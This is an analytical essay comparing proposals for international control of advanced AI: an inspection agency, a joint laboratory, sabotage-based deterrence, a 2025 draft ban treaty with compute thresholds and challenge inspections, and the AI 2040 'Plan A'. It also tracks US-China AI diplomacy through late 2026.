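In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies would continue to build AI systems, but an international authority could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, demand audits and restrict how the company released the system. In June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea but that only member states could create such an agency.

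A treaty creating an AI inspection agency would fit within the present international order. States would stay sovereign, companies would keep their technology, and the leader would keep its lead, because passing an inspection doesn't oblige anyone to share. But AI inspectors would have a harder job than those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check whether nuclear material is missing. They would have to judge whether a system is dangerous, and nobody has a reliable test for that. If the new agency, like the nuclear one, had to refer serious violations to the Security Council, the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, could each veto any action.

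The United Nations has not created an international agency for AI. A group of experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres stopped short of recommending one in 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to report on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, with the first dialogue due in Geneva in July 2026. Neither covers military AI or has the power to inspect, so they are closer to the UN's climate panel than to its nuclear agency. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai, but mainly to share the technology and coordinate rules.

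### One laboratory for everybody

Some people call for a much more ambitious "Baruch Plan for AI". In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar scheme, a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop the most advanced AI in one highly secure laboratory on behalf of its member states. Governments would ban such work everywhere else. The plan closely resembles the authority that Lilienthal's consultants designed. In both cases, the monopoly would make violations easy to recognise, because any rival project would be a violation.

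A joint laboratory would also be a new form of international order, because a body above the states would hold the dangerous technology. The leading country would give up its advantage at the start, since its best researchers and systems would have to move into the laboratory.

The plan is weaker than the atomic plan it is modeled on because a country could benefit from a seizure much sooner. The consultants expected a country that seized an atomic plant to need about a year to make a useful number of bombs. A host country that seized the AI laboratory might copy the weights of its best system the same day and run them on its own chips. The members could divide the laboratory among several countries, or each hold part of the key that unlocks the weights. Either measure would help, but a government with soldiers in the building and plenty of time might still get the weights.

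### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which needs no treaty. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with attacks on its data centres. Each government would expect this and hold back. They thought the leading AI powers were already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

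The proposal's logic is closer to preventive war than to mutual assured destruction, which its name echoes. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate for an attack that everybody can see. Under this proposal, it has to act before any attack, based on its own estimate of what a rival's project will soon be able to do. Suppose its analysts think that one in ten of a rival's large projects is dangerous, but can't tell which. To be safe, the government has to sabotage all ten. Nine of those attacks are unnecessary, and any of the ten could start a war with a nuclear power.

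Deterrence based on the threat of damaging data centres also differs from nuclear deterrence, which hidden missile submarines make more stable. A data centre that nobody can find or damage removes the threat, so governments have good reason to build one.

Like Brodie's deterrence, the arrangement has the advantage that a country can begin it without its rival's consent. It also limits the leader's advantage, because other countries will tolerate a lead only up to a point. But it leaves international anarchy unchanged, and the danger it creates might be the best reason for the same governments to negotiate something safer.

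### A ban run by two governments

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, much as Clark and Sohn had done for world federation. The treaty would ban superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

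Nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before training it, so they limit the amount of training instead. They measure this in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer has to disclose its code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing.
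- Below 10²², anyone may train a system without asking.

Companies had already trained systems above this limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 systems above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these systems but could train them only a little further.

Governments would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (the H100 was a leading AI chip in 2023) would have to be in a declared facility, where monitors could check how the chips were being used. Governments would start with the largest groups. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

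| Size of group, in H100s | Time needed to reach the forbidden level | When governments should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match the time an undeclared group would need to break the main rule, except for the largest groups. This is sensible, but the treaty's text gives governments only 120 days to find everything, so negotiators would have to decide which timetable applies.

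New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Existing chips are harder to track, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Negotiators would therefore worry about hidden chips as much as their predecessors in 1946 worried about hidden bombs.

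The treaty would also forbid research on better training methods, which is its most intrusive rule. The proposal cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, the same work would need 243 times fewer operations. Work that now takes 16 chips two years would then take them three days, and limits on large data centres would be useless. If the estimate is roughly right, a lasting ban on large training runs needs some ban on research.

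Checking this would require monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and propose that officials interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Lilienthal's consultants rejected a very similar measure because they thought Americans would find it obnoxious. Scher and colleagues also dislike it, but see no other way to check.

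An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the system. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Other countries could suggest amendments, which the Council could adopt or ignore. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. Other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

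The proposed agreement is an arms control treaty for the United States and China, since each keeps a veto and the right to leave. It comes close to a new international order for other countries, because two foreign governments would decide what their industries may do, even if they never joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, but it lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. The inequality in the proposed agreement is easier to defend because the United States and China would also have to stop developing dangerous AI.

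The American lead would disappear. The proposal acknowledges this as a cost but treats a race to superintelligence as riskier. It argues that the United States could not solve the problem by pausing alone, because the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It also suggests starting gradually, with joint declarations, hotlines, notice of large training projects and tests of inspection methods before any limits apply, so that neither country would have to give up much before seeing how the other behaved.

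### A suspected hidden project

A worked example shows what the treaty could and could not do. Suppose it is in force, and a whistleblower tells the American government that an aluminium smelter in another member country conceals 10,000 H100s. The chips would use about 7 megawatts, which is hard to notice at a smelter that uses hundreds. The procedure would run roughly like this:

1. Washington informs the suspected government and the Council. That government has to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
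2. If the explanation is unconvincing, Washington requests a challenge inspection. Both Council members have to approve it.
3. The government must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, foreign officials may watch it and search people and vehicles leaving.
4. Inspectors acceptable to both governments go in. Racks of chips and their cooling equipment are obvious from inside.
5. If the inspectors find a violation, the Council can order closer monitoring, take the chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

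If the government uses all five days, at least six days pass before anyone enters. In six days 10,000 chips can perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit. Another article allows Washington to go straight to the Council, which could save most of this time. The procedure seems workable as long as the United States and China agree.

If the smelter were in China, China could refuse the inspection, reject the inspectors, or block a finding that it had broken the treaty, because Scher and colleagues do not require a Council member to recuse itself when it is the suspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and the suspect has no vote. But no member asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so better voting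 rules would not be enough.

The American government would still have its own intelligence and could learn something from a Chinese refusal. It could also act alone, because the treaty lets any member with "credible evidence" of a serious violation use cyberattacks, seizure or military strikes as a last resort. The Council reviews such action only afterwards, and the United States could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so extending self-defence to cover it would be a large change to the rules on war.

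Members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but either China or the United States seems unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own data centre. Between the two countries that matter most, the treaty would therefore still depend on the threat of sabotage, though they would have much better information about when to use it. Baruch's plan tried to take the veto away from violators, which gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse. The 2025 draft keeps the veto, which makes the treaty easier for its two main members to accept but also easier for them to break.

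### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a plan in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. It stresses that this "Plan A" is a recommendation, not a prediction. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the race to superintelligence led to extinction or to permanent rule by a few people. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, and an old and simple idea.

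In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 describes a sequence in which countries would first declare their chips. Everyone would then stop training new systems, though they could probably go on running old ones. After long negotiations, training would resume, and the leading companies would have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. Gromyko might have found this order easier to accept than Baruch's, because both sides would disclose information and halt work at about the same time.

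Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), explain that under Plan A each country would regulate its own companies while everybody else checked, with no global regulator. Plan A would therefore be a treaty within the present international order, although a very demanding one. They report that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

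An international agreement on dangerous AI depends on countries being able to check what a rival's chips are doing without learning its secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that countries could check compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install simple monitoring devices and build one data centre that both sides had verified, which could analyse records from the other centres while keeping the contents private. Nobody has yet tried this between rivals on a large scale, so the estimate is a forecast.

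Plan A shares Bohr's preference for openness. It requires companies to publish better training methods, while the 2025 draft forbids people to share them. Publication helps a secret project, but it also helps the project's competitors. Suppose a secret project holds the entire undeclared 1 per cent of compute. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, the project needs a little over four years to do what all the declared chips together can do now. It stays behind as long as the others keep improving. If they stop for a long time and the project can improve its own methods, it starts to catch up. This is a good argument for keeping the pause short, but it assumes that slow, open progress is safe.

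Plan A would also deliberately end the leader's advantage by letting dozens of companies around the world catch up. This addresses the complaint that the Baruch Plan preserved American dominance, but it would require an American president to give up more than Truman was willing to.

Under "mutually assured compute destruction", one part of the proposed deal, each side would be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or the centres might be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. Suppose each country has 10 units of compute when the deal begins and 100 five years later. If one side breaks the deal, both fall back to about 10, so neither can use the years of cooperation to prepare a decisive lead.

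But nobody can destroy the published algorithms. If they tripled in efficiency each year over those five years, the remaining 10 units would do as much work as about 2,400 units would have done at the start. Slower progress under the deal would reduce this number, but would not return the world to its earlier state.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that exposed data centres, unlike missile submarines, are valuable hostages, and that a government afraid of losing its own might seize or destroy its rival's first. He adds that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries, not convenient pieces of land. The second point is clearly right, but the first is only partly right, because a country that has lost its data centres still has its switch for the other side's. A surprise attack on bombers parked on airfields would have prevented retaliation,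 but one on data centres would not. That would change if a government could secretly disable the switches, and a false alarm could still destroy a lot of expensive equipment.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) lists other ways the plan might fail, including that the treaty falls through or that verification is harder than expected. Even perfect monitoring could make no difference if regulators defer to the companies or leaders explain away a warning because they want to go ahead.

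The plans answer the questions of 1946 very differently.

| | Agency | Joint laboratory | Threat of sabotage | 2025 draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the technology? | Companies | The laboratory | Each state and its companies | Nobody builds superintelligence; companies keep existing systems | Many companies in many countries |
| What do others inspect? | Systems above a threshold | Any large project elsewhere | Whatever spies can find | Chips, training and researchers | Chips, algorithms and models |
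| Who enforces? | Probably the Security Council | Member states | Any rival | The two-member Council, or any member acting alone | Each state at home, and the rival through its hold on compute |
| What comes first? | Inspection | A ban elsewhere and shared research | Nothing | Declarations and hotlines, then limits | Declared chips, then a pause |
| What happens to the lead? | The leader keeps it | Members share it | Rivals limit it | It disappears | Openness removes it |
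| Is this a new order? | No | Yes | No | Nearly, except for the United States and China | No |

### The exchange in *Persuasion*

Andrea Miotti, one of the three people behind the joint laboratory, now runs the non-profit ControlAI. In June 2026 he argued in the magazine Persuasion for an international ban on building AI systems much more capable than people, because he thinks there is no prospect of controlling them. Under the proposed treaty, members would forbid such systems at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders. Critics doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify any of these arrangements.

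Miotti thinks a ban is enforceable for now because the chip supply chain is narrow and large data centres are visible from space. He points out that researchers mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. But better algorithms and smaller chips might make monitoring impossible within a few years, so he wants governments to act soon.

Miotti's answer to people who call a treaty unrealistic is weaker. He says critics once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence may explain much of that. The five recognised nuclear powers also never had to give up their weapons, whereas his ban would require the leading countries to give up what they are competing for. He also doesn't explain what members would do if the United States or China cheated.

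A veteran of the computer industry replied in Persuasion in July. He accepted that governments should test and approve powerful AI systems, but thought that fears of extinction came from science fiction. He made four main arguments:

- AI is more likely to save people than to destroy them. It could help design a deadly virus, but it could also help design a vaccine, or deal with an asteroid or a collapse in food supplies.
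- Intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and nobody can measure it on one scale that covers people and machines.
- Programs have written other programs since the early days of computing, and nearly every process of improvement eventually levels off.
- Machines will not spontaneously develop goals of their own, least of all the goal of exterminating people.

The vaccine argument is a good reason not to stop all AI, and none of these plans would do so. Scher and colleagues would keep existing systems and encourage specialised ones for medicine and science. The world would still lose whatever more advanced general systems might have discovered, and that loss could be very large if a ban lasted decades.

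The difficulty of measuring intelligence doesn't rule out a treaty, because inspectors can count chips and calculations instead, but it does make it harder to know where to set the limits. AI improvement may well level off, but it could do so far above human ability. The most important disagreement is whether AI systems might pursue harmful goals. People have to settle it by testing the systems rather than by calling the idea preposterous.

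### What governments have agreed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. On 23 September both men briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press.

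Two days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' statements.

The two governments described even this agreement in different terms. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses "AI". Donald Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", a term that usually has a much narrower meaning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the term.

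On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The American government had taken some firmer steps alone when it saw a threat to national security. Miotti wrote in Persuasion that it had used export controls to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's systems, which forced the company to disable the systems.

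According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced systems before release. The aim was to reduce shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

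Six days later the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Remote access lets a Chinese company that cannot buy such chips rent time on them in another country. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected to the restriction.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety and said that AI should always remain under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed and would not allow global regulation that might stifle AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report. His position seems to rule out an agency or a joint laboratory while he is in office, but it doesn't quite rule out a deal between the two governments.

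The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country would launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi agreed to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent gave no text and mentioned no way of checking compliance. Inspectors would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had really made a decision or had just approved a machine's recommendation.

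All of this roughly matches the first steps that Scher and colleagues suggested, with declarations and hotlines but no limits on what anyone may build. Nothing yet requires the leading country to give up its advantage, and Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese systems was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

The chip restrictions might make a later treaty harder to verify. Bessent noted that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. But if they succeed, China will have a chip supply chain that doesn't involve TSMC or Nvidia, and every plan that relies on tracking chips will need Chinese cooperation from the factory onwards.

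The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm mood and an unresolved dispute over chips. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, thought the two governments might start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust. They planned to meet again in Miami in December.
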